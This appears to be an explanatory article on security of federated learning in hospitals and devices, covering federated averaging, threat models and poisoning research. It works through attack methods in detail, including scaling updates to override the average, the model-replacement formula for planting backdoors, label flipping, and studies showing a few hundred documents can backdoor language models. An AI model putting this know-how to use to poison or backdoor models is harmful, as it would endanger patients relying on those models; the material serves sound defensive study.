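# Security and robustness requirements for federated learning in healthcare, IoT and edge computing

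## How federated learning works in hospitals and on small devices

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many organisations or devices hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant, such as a hospital or phone, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a server only an update, which is the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The server combines the updates and sends out the improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Google, introduced the name and described the method for phones, which hold photos and typed text that are useful for training but private.

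Federated learning also interests hospitals because one hospital may see too few patients with a given disease to train a model, and privacy law makes it hard to pool records. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD (2025), gives brain tumours as a case in which no single site held enough data and a federation solved the problem. Even when records stay at each hospital, updates can leak information about patients, and a participant can easily corrupt a plain average of updates.

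### One round of federated averaging

Suppose ten hospitals want a classifier that takes a chest X-ray and answers "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Together they hold 100,000 labelled images. A large children's hospital has 28,000 of them and nine general hospitals have 8,000 each. They agree on one model design, and somebody (a ministry, a company, one of the ten) runs the server. Training then proceeds in rounds, and a round has five steps in the template that Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give in their survey of the field:

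1. The server selects the participants for this round. With ten hospitals it simply takes all ten.
2. The server sends each hospital the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each hospital trains on its own images. The program works through them in small batches and after every batch shifts the parameters slightly, in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. With 32 images to a batch, one pass over 8,000 images makes 250 such shifts.
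4. Each hospital subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it ended with. The difference is its update, and it goes to the server together with the number of images behind it.
5. The server adds the weighted sum of the updates to the old model.

The last step is the core of the method, which McMahan and colleagues named federated averaging:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

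Here $w_t$ is the model at the start of round $t$, $K$ is the number of hospitals in the round, $\Delta_k$ is the update from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is the number of images that hospital trained on, and $n$ is the total number of images across all hospitals in the round. McMahan and colleagues' formula averages the trained models rather than the updates. The result is the same because the weights $n_k/n$ sum to one, so the weighted average of the ten models $w_t + \Delta_k$ equals $w_t$ plus the weighted sum of the updates.

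For example, a model parameter might start at 0.500. Training at the children's hospital raises it to 0.600, an update of +0.100, while training at each of the nine general hospitals lowers it to 0.490, an update of −0.010. The weighted sum of the updates is 0.28 × 0.100 − 9 × 0.08 × 0.010 = 0.0208, so the new value is 0.5208. The parameter rises even though nine of the ten hospitals lowered it. With equal weights, it would have barely changed, to 0.501. The weights are based on the image counts, so a server that accepts those counts without checking them lets each hospital influence its own weight.

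A real update has one such number for every parameter. The convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, and it is very small by current standards. Nobody can tell from reading a list that long what the hospital's images were like or whether the hospital trained the model honestly.

The server starts every round by sending everyone the same model because averaging parameters can work badly when models start from different ones. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the models had started from different random parameters, but did better on the full training set than either model alone when they had started from the same ones. The long stretch of local training in step 3 reduces communication. Across their experiments, the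 method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a scheme in which participants compute a single step per round.

### A few hospitals or millions of devices

The ten hospitals are an example of cross-silo federated learning, which joins a few organisations, while cross-device federated learning joins a very large number of phones, watches or sensors. The ranges in the comparison come mostly from Avent and colleagues. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives a somewhat higher upper end for the number of organisations, in the hundreds.

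| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2 to 100, sometimes hundreds | a million or more, in principle up to ten billion |
| Taking part in one round | usually all | 50 to 5,000 devices, well under 1% |
| Computing power | servers, often with graphics processors | whatever a phone or sensor can spare |
| Connection | permanent, nearly always available | Wi-Fi or slower, often only while charging and idle |
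| Failures during a round | few | 5% of devices or more |
| Who administers the machines | the organisation's IT staff | the owner, usually without security expertise |

Two further differences matter for security. A server can identify each hospital and compare its update with earlier ones, whereas Avent and colleagues assume that a device has no lasting identity in the system and will probably take part only once. Ten hospitals can also sign a contract with one another, unlike ten million phone owners.

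Plenty of medical equipment falls between the two types. A hospital group that trains on its own bedside monitors has many weak devices, as in the cross-device case, but one IT department manages them all. Avent and colleagues present the two types as examples and expect other combinations, so a planner does better to consider each row of the table separately than to pick a column.

Two variants use a different layout. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same people. For example, a hospital might have their scans and an insurer their prescriptions. The participants exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of updates to a whole model. In serverless federated learning, participants send their parameters directly to one another, and no central machine combines them.

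### Systems in use

The largest federated learning systems run on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta have all built production systems, and that Google alone had launched more than thirty language models this way for Gboard, its Android keyboard. These models suggest the next word or rank possible corrections. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that a training round succeeds only if a preset minimum number of phones report back.

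Only a small share of the available devices may take part in training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese keyboard model trained over 38 days in 3,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones in each round. In total, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, so each round used about one in 5,500 of them. Only 8.5 million ever contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it, for instance because someone unplugged the phone. The server was more likely to pick phones that were often available, or available when few others were, so the contributors were not a representative sample of users. The expectation that a device takes part only once does not hold either, since in an English-language run a single phone could appear in up to eight of 5,000 rounds.

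In Google's 2026 system, phones no longer compute updates. They encrypt their training data and upload it for training inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a server's processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The Japanese model was trained on all 17.8 million uploads, which arrived in about six days. The largest model that Daly and colleagues have trained this way has 10 million parameters. Whether this is still federated learning depends on the definition. Under the 2019 survey's definition, raw data must stay with the participant. In 2024 the Google team proposed defining the field by participants' control over how their data is used, wherever the computing happens. The difference is considerable for a hospital, because patient records would leave the building under the newer arrangement, though only in encrypted form.

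Hospital federations are smaller and newer. In 2026 Taiwan's health ministry launched a national platform on which it acts as the server. The ministry sends a model to the hospitals, they compute on their own electronic records, and the ministry combines the results. UDN's *衛福部啟動高算力暨聯邦學習平台 16家醫院完成聯邦運算試行* reports that four medical centres and their branches, 16 hospitals in total, have completed a trial. The ministry has also sent a model to Mahidol University in Thailand to check how it performs abroad.

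In Europe, Apheris, which operates federated networks for medical and pharmaceutical research, works with T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. Deutsche Telekom said ahead of a trade fair in October 2026 that each hospital trains locally and sends its parameters to a cloud in Germany, where Apheris combines them. The companies also say that one Apheris network connects several hospitals with data on more than 50,000 patients, but they describe analysis at the individual sites, which does not necessarily mean that the hospitals train a shared model. A much smaller feasibility study from 2025 used 512 MRI cases from three institutions to mark multiple sclerosis lesions.

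Such projects are still the exception. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on federations between organisations, mainly in healthcare and finance, for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, and found that adoption remains limited. One platform developer told them that the obstacles are more often organisational or contractual than technical. The interviews ended in September 2025, before the Taiwanese launch, but a trial at 16 hospitals does not overturn the finding. Limited adoption also affects how far the research on attacks and defences can be trusted, because most researchers have no production system to experiment on, as Avent and colleagues point out, and work with simulations.

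### Why honest participants disagree

In the ten-hospital example, the children's hospital pulled a parameter up while the other nine pulled it down. This does not necessarily mean that something is wrong, because participants in a federation nearly always have heterogeneous (non-IID) data, meaning that its distribution differs between participants. The survey by Avent and colleagues distinguishes several kinds of difference, and a chest X-ray federation could easily have all of them.

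The same pneumonia can look different at two hospitals because X-ray machines from different makers produce different contrast and grain. Patients' ages also affect the images. In infants, the thymus, a gland that later shrinks, casts a broad shadow that a model trained on adults might mistake for disease. The mix of diagnoses differs too, because a children's hospital sees different infections from a clinic with mostly elderly patients. One department may label a faint shadow as pneumonia while another waits for a blood test, so two nearly identical images can carry opposite labels. The number of images also differs, with 28,000 at one hospital and 8,000 at the other. All of these differences can change over time, for example when a hospital replaces its machines.

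The remedy depends on how the hospitals' data differ. If the hospitals agree on what counts as pneumonia and only their images look different, one shared model can in principle learn to handle them all. If they would label the same image differently, no single model can match every hospital's labels, and each hospital may need a version adapted to its own practice.

Heterogeneity also makes security harder, because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from a ward that treats infants. Laboratory results on telling the two apart should be read with some caution. Most of the experiments that Avent and colleagues surveyed created heterogeneity artificially by dividing one uniform dataset by label, so that one simulated participant got mostly sevens and another mostly twos. This imitates different mixes of diagnoses, but not differences in X-ray machines or in what doctors count as pneumonia.

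### What there is to protect

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by which of three common security requirements they violate.

- **Integrity** means that the model's answers follow from honest training and not from an attacker's wishes. A classifier that calls certain X-rays healthy because somebody wanted it to has lost its integrity.
- **Availability** means that the hospitals can get a working model when they need one. A crashed server violates it, but so does poisoning that makes the model useless for everybody. In NIST's scheme a classifier that has become no better than a coin toss therefore counts as an availability failure, although a doctor would simply call it wrong.
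- **Confidentiality** means that nobody learns more about the patients, or about the model, than they are entitled to. The machine-learning literature mostly says "privacy" instead. AEPD warns against assuming that the updates or the finished model are anonymous.

Attacks on integrity and availability during training are called poisoning. Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns something wrong. For example, an intruder might relabel pneumonia images as healthy in one hospital's archive, and the hospital's unaltered training program would then train on the false labels. Model poisoning replaces the result of honest training with a manipulated update. To do this, the attacker must control what the participant sends or alter the update on its way to the server.

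Either method can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a classifier might label any X-ray with a small bright square in the corner "no pneumonia" but behave normally on X-rays without the square. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. If testers add the square to 200 X-rays of patients with pneumonia and the classifier labels 180 of them "no pneumonia", the rate is 90%. The test should leave out healthy patients, because "no pneumonia" is the correct label for them and counting it would inflate the rate. Researchers measure accuracy on ordinary images separately, and the same classifier can score 95% on them.

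## How a participant can corrupt the shared model

A poisoned update enters the shared model in the same way as an honest one, through the weighted sum in federated averaging. If hospital $m$ is malicious, its share of the sum can be written separately:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \neq m} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k + \frac{n_m}{n}\,\Delta_m$$

The attacker chooses its update $\Delta_m$ and, if the server does not check image counts, $n_m$ as well. Its influence on one round depends on its weight and on the size and direction of its update. Its influence over a whole training run also depends on how often it takes part and how many participants it controls.

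### Pushing the average off course

In untargeted poisoning, a participant tries only to make the model worse, for example by sending the reverse of the update that honest training produced. If nine of ten equally weighted hospitals send +1 for a single parameter and the tenth sends −1, the mean is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, instead of the 1 it would be if all ten were honest. Training is slightly slower, but the parameter still moves in the right direction.

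Now the tenth hospital multiplies its update by ten. The mean becomes (9 − 10)/10 = −0.1, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction to the other nine hospitals' updates. If the tenth hospital sent −19, the mean would be −1. It can produce any mean $v$ by sending $10v - 9$, so a plain average does not limit how far one participant can move the parameter. Adding more honest hospitals does not help, because the attacker can send a larger number.

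Lying about the image count is a weaker method. If the tenth hospital sends −1 but claims ten times as many images as each of the others, the mean is (9 − 10)/19, or about −0.05. The mean can't go below −1 however many images the hospital claims, because a weighted average lies between its smallest and largest inputs.

A server that gave all ten hospitals equal weight and cut every update to the range from −1 to +1 would keep the mean at 0.8 or above. It needs both measures because an attacker with an inflated count can do a lot of damage with an update of ordinary size. The attacker can still choose the direction of its update, and with millions of parameters there are many directions. Attackers can also shape updates to pass filters they know about, as *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated against 13 existing defences.

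### Wrong labels

Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which an intruder changes the labels on training data, for example by marking a hospital's pneumonia images as healthy. The resulting update trains the shared model to misclassify such images, but it is about as large as any other update, so a limit on update size will rarely catch it. The damage depends mostly on how much weight the hospital's update is given when the updates are combined.

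When the data are heterogeneous, a participant can do more damage than its weight suggests. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) warns that attackers can exploit the skew in local updates to manipulate the shared model. For example, if nearly all the images of infants come from the children's hospital and somebody flips the labels there, the nine general hospitals have hardly any correctly labelled images of infants to correct the model.

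Nobody can reliably recognise label flipping from the update alone, because honest hospitals that use different rules to diagnose pneumonia also label similar images differently.

### Backdoors and model replacement

To plant a backdoor, the attacker trains on two sets of examples at once. Fenaux and colleagues write the goal as making the sum of two errors as small as possible:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{(x,y)\in d} L(w;x,y) \;+ \sum_{(x',y')\in b} L(w;x',y')$$

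Here $L$ measures how wrong the model $w$ is on one example, $d$ contains ordinary images with their correct labels, and $b$ contains images with the trigger, labelled with the attacker's chosen answer. The trigger can be artificial, like the bright square in the corner of an X-ray, or a natural feature of the scene. A natural trigger is worse in one respect, because nobody has to tamper with an image when the model is in use. If the trigger were the outline of a common pacemaker, the classifier would give the attacker's answer for every patient with that pacemaker.

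When a participant simply trains on such a mixture and sends the result, averaging shrinks the backdoor along with the rest of the update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found that this plain form of poisoning failed when a single attacker took part in a single round. They introduced a stronger method, model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its update to make up for the averaging. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $X$ and wants it to become the next shared model. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ in the averaging formula and solving for the attacker's update gives

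$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{n_m}(X - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq m}\frac{n_k}{n_m}\,\Delta_k \;\approx\; \frac{n}{n_m}(X - w_t)$$

The approximation holds late in training, when the honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel out. In the single-parameter example, the nine updates of +1 offset most of the attacker's −10. If the honest updates had summed to zero, the same −10 would have moved the mean to −1, the value the attacker wanted.

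The multiplier $n/n_m$ is the inverse of the attacker's weight. It is 12.5 for a general hospital with 8% of the images and about 3.6 for the children's hospital, and it was 100 in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments. Limits on update size mainly restrict this multiplication, which matters less to a participant with a large weight.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated participants, ten per round, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The backdoor made the model label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. In the second, 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round, trained a model to predict the next word, and the attacker wanted the model to end a particular sentence with a particular word. A single malicious update raised the backdoor's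 success rate to almost 100% without affecting accuracy on the main task.

The attack also needed far fewer participants than data poisoning. On the photographs, an attacker with 1% of the participants did as well as a data poisoner with 20%. In word prediction, about eight participants were enough for 50% success. For data poisoning to match that, the paper gives 400 participants in one place and 2.5%, or roughly 2,000, in another. The photograph tests used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three unseen images per trigger, so they are weaker evidence of how the model would treat other green cars.

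Researchers disagree about how realistic model replacement is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes it as highly effective but hard to carry out in practical systems, because it assumes a stronger attacker. It presents slow poisoning over several rounds as more realistic, though a participant acting alone needs more poisoned data, which makes the attack easier to detect.

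Gradual poisoning suits a hospital better than a phone, because a hospital can send a moderately poisoned update in every round and its update makes up a larger part of the average. In an experiment by Fenaux and colleagues, one malicious participant out of 20 planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier with a standard data-poisoning attack that was not designed to evade a defence. The failure of plain poisoning in 2018, when the attacker had one round and a hundredth of the influence, is therefore weak evidence that a federation of ten hospitals would be safe from it.

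### Why ordinary accuracy can stay the same

A hospital would normally judge a new model by its accuracy on a set of test images, but a model with a backdoor can still score well. If the trigger is an artificial square, no ordinary test image contains it. If it is a natural feature that appears in 20 of 10,000 test X-rays, the classifier can get all 20 wrong and lose only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Natural features can be rare in real datasets too; Bagdasaryan and colleagues found just 30 green cars in all of CIFAR-10.

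The attacker also trains the model to behave well on everything else. The first sum in the training goal penalises mistakes on ordinary images, so the attacker's program adjusts the parameters that the main task needs only enough to recognise the trigger. A network with millions of parameters can usually learn both the main task and the trigger. For the word predictor, Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed the model's response to one sentence and little else, so the attacker's model stayed close to the honest one.

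Backdoors are harder to plant with some triggers than with others. The researchers needed 20,000 ordinary images to plant one that a pixel pattern could activate on any photograph. With fewer, the model labelled most inputs as birds, which would be easy to notice. The average participant in that experiment held only 500 images, so a small hospital might struggle to plant such a backdoor unnoticed, although it could still ruin the model.

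### Why some backdoors fade

Once the attacker stops, further training by honest participants may overwrite the backdoor. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on one task can lose its ability to perform another that it is no longer trained on. How quickly this happens depends on the honest participants' data. Training changes parameters to reduce errors, and if no honest hospital has an image with the trigger, the backdoor never causes an error during their training. It can then be overwritten only as a side effect of other changes.

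The results from 2018 fit this account. The striped-wall backdoor lasted better than the green-car one, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest this is because green cars resemble the honest participants' images more closely. In word prediction, backdoors that used a common sentence faded sooner than those that used an unusual one, but even a weak backdoor remained effective for more than 20 rounds. The network's structure probably also contributed. About 94% of the word predictor's parameters represent individual words, and participants update only the parameters for words in their own text, so the parameters for the words in a rare sentence hardly change.

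In the photograph experiments, the backdoor's success rate dropped after the attack and then rose again over later rounds, without further help from the attacker. A low success rate one round after a suspicious update is therefore weak evidence that the model has recovered.

The shared model also forgets a backdoor only through further training. If a federation stops after a fixed number of rounds and installs the final model in its hospitals, a backdoor from the last round stays there until somebody retrains or replaces the model. The model replacement attack also works best late in training.

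### A test on medical images

Most of this evidence comes from tests on images of cars and birds and on Reddit posts. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on medical images with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text descriptions. They kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and trained only the part that assigns the diagnosis or tissue type. Five simulated participants, each holding mostly images of one class, trained for 50 rounds.

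The images came from three datasets in the MedMNIST collection. PathMNIST contains colorectal tissue in nine classes, OrganAMNIST has CT images of organs in eleven, and TissueMNIST has kidney cells in eight. The researchers compared plain federated averaging (FedAvg) with three variants. FedProx penalises local models that move too far from the shared one, FedPer gives each participant a personal classifier that the server does not average, and FedBN keeps certain normalisation settings local. All figures in the comparison are percentages. Cells with three figures show results for the settings that Fime and colleagues label weak, medium and strong.

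| Dataset | Method | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy on clean images after poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | FedAvg | 84.7 | 18.7 in all three | 99.9 in all three |
| | FedProx | 75.5 | 76.0 / 76.3 / 76.1 | 50.7 / 56.0 / 53.6 |
| | FedPer | 75.8 | 82.2 / 82.9 / 83.0 | 9.4 / 11.4 / 11.4 |
| | FedBN | 72.9 | 39.5 / 37.3 / 41.5 | 49.1 / 65.8 / 61.0 |
| OrganAMNIST | FedAvg | 90.1 | 33.2 in all three | 70.8 in all three |
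| | FedProx | 76.1 | 61.3 / 65.3 / 60.7 | 50.2 / 41.0 / 45.7 |
| | FedPer | 40.8 | 40.6 / 35.8 / 32.7 | 0 in all three |
| | FedBN | 72.9 | 44.7 / 45.3 / 44.7 | 49.9 / 59.2 / 47.9 |
| TissueMNIST | FedAvg | 59.0 | 32.1 in all three | 100 in all three |
| | FedProx | 46.0 | 45.0 / 43.5 / 43.8 | 99.8 / 99.9 / 100.0 |
| | FedPer | 46.0 | 32.1 in all three | 100 in all three |
| | FedBN | 41.7 | 41.2 / 41.9 / 41.3 | 99.6 / 97.0 / 99.7 |

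The attack success rates near 100% for plain averaging probably do not show a hidden backdoor. Accuracy on clean PathMNIST images fell from 84.7% to 18.7%, and on TissueMNIST it fell to 32.07% for both FedAvg and FedPer at every setting. Most likely, these models gave the same answer to almost every image, and that answer was right for 32.07% of the test set. If it was also the attacker's chosen answer, the attack success rate would be close to 100% with or without a trigger. Such an attack destroys the model's availability, and a hospital would notice it in the first accuracy test.

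The FedProx results on TissueMNIST are more worrying. The attack succeeded almost every time and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.5 points, as expected of a hidden backdoor. However, the model was right less than half the time, so it would be unlikely to reach a clinic. On PathMNIST, where the FedProx model was more useful, it lost no accuracy and gave the attacker's answer for about half of the images containing the trigger.

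The 0% for FedPer on OrganAMNIST is weak evidence for personal classifiers, because that model was right only 40.8% of the time before anyone poisoned it. If the encoder is fixed and each participant keeps its own classifier, no trained parameters pass between participants, so a backdoor should have no way to spread. That would explain the 0%, but not the 100% on TissueMNIST.

Fime and colleagues do not state what the trigger was, how many images they poisoned or how many of the five participants were malicious, details that might settle the matter. They define weak, medium and strong only for a different kind of attack, which may be why the FedAvg results are identical across all three.

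Most of the paper covers the other kind of attack, which alters the pixels of an image at the moment of diagnosis and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers tested three strengths, which limit how much each pixel may change: 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 on their scale. Projected gradient descent, a common version of the attack, reduced the FedAvg model's accuracy on OrganAMNIST from 90.1% to 77.0% at the weakest strength, 64.4% at the middle one and 49.1% at the strongest. On TissueMNIST, the weakest attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%. By the researchers' measure of visual similarity, the weakest changes were imperceptible in all three datasets and the strongest were visible in all three. Because these attacks alter inputs, the results don't measure how easily a participant can corrupt training.

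Such experiments need little computing power with MedMNIST, but its standard images measure only 28 by 28 pixels, and Fime and colleagues resized theirs to 224 by 224. A clinical X-ray is thousands of pixels across, and the sign of disease may occupy a small part of it. The experiment supports the general point that averaging can carry a poisoned update into a medical classifier, but it cannot be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed in a hospital, where scanners differ, software may crop or filter images first, and a radiologist often checks the result. These conditions could weaken a trigger, though natural differences between scanners could also act as one.

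### Poisoned text and language models

Hospitals increasingly want models that read and write clinical text, and the research on poisoning these models comes from centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, a 2025 paper in Nature Communications, uses real patient data to test attacks in disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment. It reports that poisoned examples during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, could manipulate both open and proprietary models.

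An attacker with access to a model's parameters can insert false information without poisoned text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports that directly changing 1.1% of a model's parameters inserted false biomedical facts while the model kept its performance on other tasks. The researchers confirmed the effect on 1,025 such facts. This is closer to model poisoning, since a malicious participant in a federation can also edit parameters without training, although averaging would dilute the edit.

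A few hundred bad documents can corrupt a language model even when its training set is very large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

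Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the output from English to German. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned text, but they could not say why.

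The result suggests that a large amount of honest data may not be enough to protect a hospital federation. It does not show that 250 poisoned patient notes at one hospital would corrupt the shared model, because in Souly and colleagues' experiments every poisoned document acted directly on the one model being trained. In a federation, poisoned notes act on one hospital's copy, and the server then multiplies that hospital's update by its weight. A federated experiment would be needed to test whether a near-constant number of poisoned notes still suffices after averaging, and whether the number needed grows with the number of hospitals.

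The shared model can also be poisoned before the first round. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) points out that clinical researchers often build on shared language models whose training text came from the web or from crowdsourcing. A federation that starts from such a model inherits any backdoor in its initial parameters $w_0$, and no check on the hospitals' updates would find it.

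## What is at stake and which attackers to plan for

Hospitals in a federation normally install the same model, so one poisoned site can cause wrong diagnoses at all the others. The federation therefore needs a threat model, which states who might attack, what they control, what they know and what they want. No federation can defend against every attacker, so the planner has to judge how much harm each one could do and how likely each is to try.

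### What can go wrong

Suppose ten hospitals share a model that reads biopsies. Each hospital examines 20,000 biopsies a year, and one in 500 shows a certain rare cancer, so the federation has 400 such patients a year. If a poisoned model misses 60% of them, 240 patients a year get a wrong result, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.12 percentage points. Each hospital would have about two extra misses a month among some 1,670 biopsies. A pathologist who checks every slide would catch some of these, but one who trusts the model would probably catch fewer.

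Errors that affect one group of patients are also easy to explain away. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) points out that such errors resemble the health disparities doctors already know about, so nobody looks for an attacker. The paper cites a kidney function formula that included the patient's race and delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation for decades, until its removal in 2022. The formula was not an attack, but it shows how long a systematic error can survive in routine care.

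A small loss of accuracy for everybody can go unnoticed too. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches 78% to 82% with one. The operator, who has no reliable benchmark for the task, may well conclude that 82% is the best anyone can do.

Leaked health data cannot be recalled. SecurityInfoWatch's *Bridewell Research Highlights Ongoing Impact of Healthcare Data Breaches Across U.S* (2026) describes a February 2026 breach at New York City Health and Hospitals, where an intruder had access to the network for two months before anyone noticed. The exposed data reportedly included medical records, fingerprints and palm prints. Unlike a bank card number, a patient's fingerprints and medical history cannot be replaced. This breach exposed stored records, not model updates, but the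 harm is just as permanent if someone infers a patient's diagnosis from an update.

On small devices, a wrong output may trigger an action before anyone checks it. A glucose monitor linked to an insulin pump can change a dose within minutes, whereas a doctor usually sees an X-ray result before acting on it. Federated learning can also train detectors that recognise malware by its network traffic. If an attacker trains such a detector to treat one malicious program's traffic as normal, every device that relies on the detector will let that program through.

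### How much poison, and for how long

Abtahi and colleagues constructed eight attack scenarios based on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. Three concern a pneumonia classifier, a clinical language model and a program that schedules operating rooms. The others cover a federation of pathology departments, a campaign of fake patients, organ allocation, triage in a crisis, and a vendor whose pretrained model carries a backdoor into dozens of hospitals. The researchers describe all eight as projections, not documented incidents.

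In the federation scenario, an attacker takes over one of 20 to 50 institutions and sends poisoned updates. The shared classifier then misclassifies rare cancers at every institution, even though the server uses robust aggregation, a way of combining updates that limits the influence of a bad minority. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovery would take more than a year, because privacy protections limit inspection and the source of the error is hard to trace. They rate their confidence in the scenario as medium, meaning it rests on studies from related fields.

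Their best-known figure is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a medical model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, however large the training set. This comes from other groups' laboratory experiments, many of them on standard benchmark images and text. One entry in their summary concerns federated training. It lists a success rate of 60% or more in a simulated federation, with 250 poisoned samples at a single malicious participant with 10,000 records. That entry cites a paper on poisoning during instruction tuning, which they also cite for ordinary, centralised language models. The paper's title does not mention federation, so a planner should trace the figure to an actual experiment before relying on it.

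Abtahi and colleagues attribute the fixed number to repetition. If training passes over the data three to five times, the model is trained on 250 poisoned samples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, whatever else is in the dataset. Neither this explanation nor the result of Souly and colleagues shows how many samples an attacker would need in a federation, where averaging dilutes their effect.

The researchers also calculate that 250 poisoned images at one of 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 images would be 0.025% of the combined data, which they call invisible to statistical checks. The percentage is right, but no one in a federation checks the combined data, because it is never in one place. At the affected hospital, the poisoned images make up about 1.2% of the data. If two doctors there relabelled a random sample of 200 images, they would have about a 92% chance of including at least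 one poisoned image. This check helps only if the doctors can see that the label is wrong and neither of them planted the images.

The detection times have a weaker basis than the sample numbers because nobody has measured how long a poisoned medical model stays in use. Abtahi and colleagues give 6 to 12 months as a common range and state that the estimates come from expert judgement.

### Who might attack

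**Malicious insiders** could be radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts or research coordinators, who can all change records as part of their normal work. Abtahi and colleagues treat them as the most feasible attackers, with motives that include money, sabotage, ideology and harm to a particular group of patients. These insiders can poison data but can't alter the training program or the update, so they can't, for example, multiply the update by ten.

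Someone could also poison a hospital's records without working there or hacking its systems. In the fake-patient scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms, which the doctors' note-taking software records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000. They have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent. Keeping several hundred paid actors quiet for that long would also be difficult, and most attackers have easier options.

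An intruder who gains access to a hospital's training computer can replace the hospital's model update with anything. The server sends this computer the current shared model in every round, so the intruder can test a malicious update on that model before submitting it. Poisoning the training data through the image archive requires less access but gives the intruder less control over the update.

**Hijacked and fake devices.** An attacker can infect real devices or register fake ones, which is called a Sybil attack. In a federation with open registration and 9,000 genuine sensors, an attacker who registers 1,000 fake ones controls 10% of the participants without breaking into any device. If all the bedside monitors in a ward run the same software, an attacker could use a single flaw to infect all of them.

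The server poses the strongest privacy threats, according to *The Federation Strikes Back*, a survey of privacy attacks by Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2025). An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives, for example by comparing one hospital's updates over many rounds. A malicious server, or one that an intruder controls, can also send out altered parameters or a changed model design to make the updates reveal more. It can also corrupt the model without any clever poisoning, because it decides which model everybody gets.

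**Curious participants.** Zhao and colleagues also describe participants who follow the protocol but try to reconstruct other participants' data. Each receives the shared model in every round. A rival hospital or an insurer might join only to attempt this reconstruction.

**Honest error.** A hospital may export its X-rays with black and white inverted, or shift a column of labels by one row after a software upgrade. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server checking for bad updates cannot distinguish these errors from a deliberate attempt to make the model worse. Honest errors are probably far more common than attacks, so a federation needs a way to exclude an update without accusing anyone.

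### How often break-ins happen

Attackers can break into hospital systems. The US Department of Health and Human Services lists health data breaches that affect at least 500 people. TechTarget's *Biggest healthcare data breaches reported to OCR in 2026, so far* (2026) counts 189 reports up to 9 June: 173 for hacking and other IT incidents, 14 for unauthorised access or disclosure, one for theft and one for loss. Together they affected more than 19 million people, though some of the breaches took place in 2025. Being small gives a hospital little protection, as one of the largest breaches, which affected 2.5 million people, was at a Texas hospital with 226 beds.

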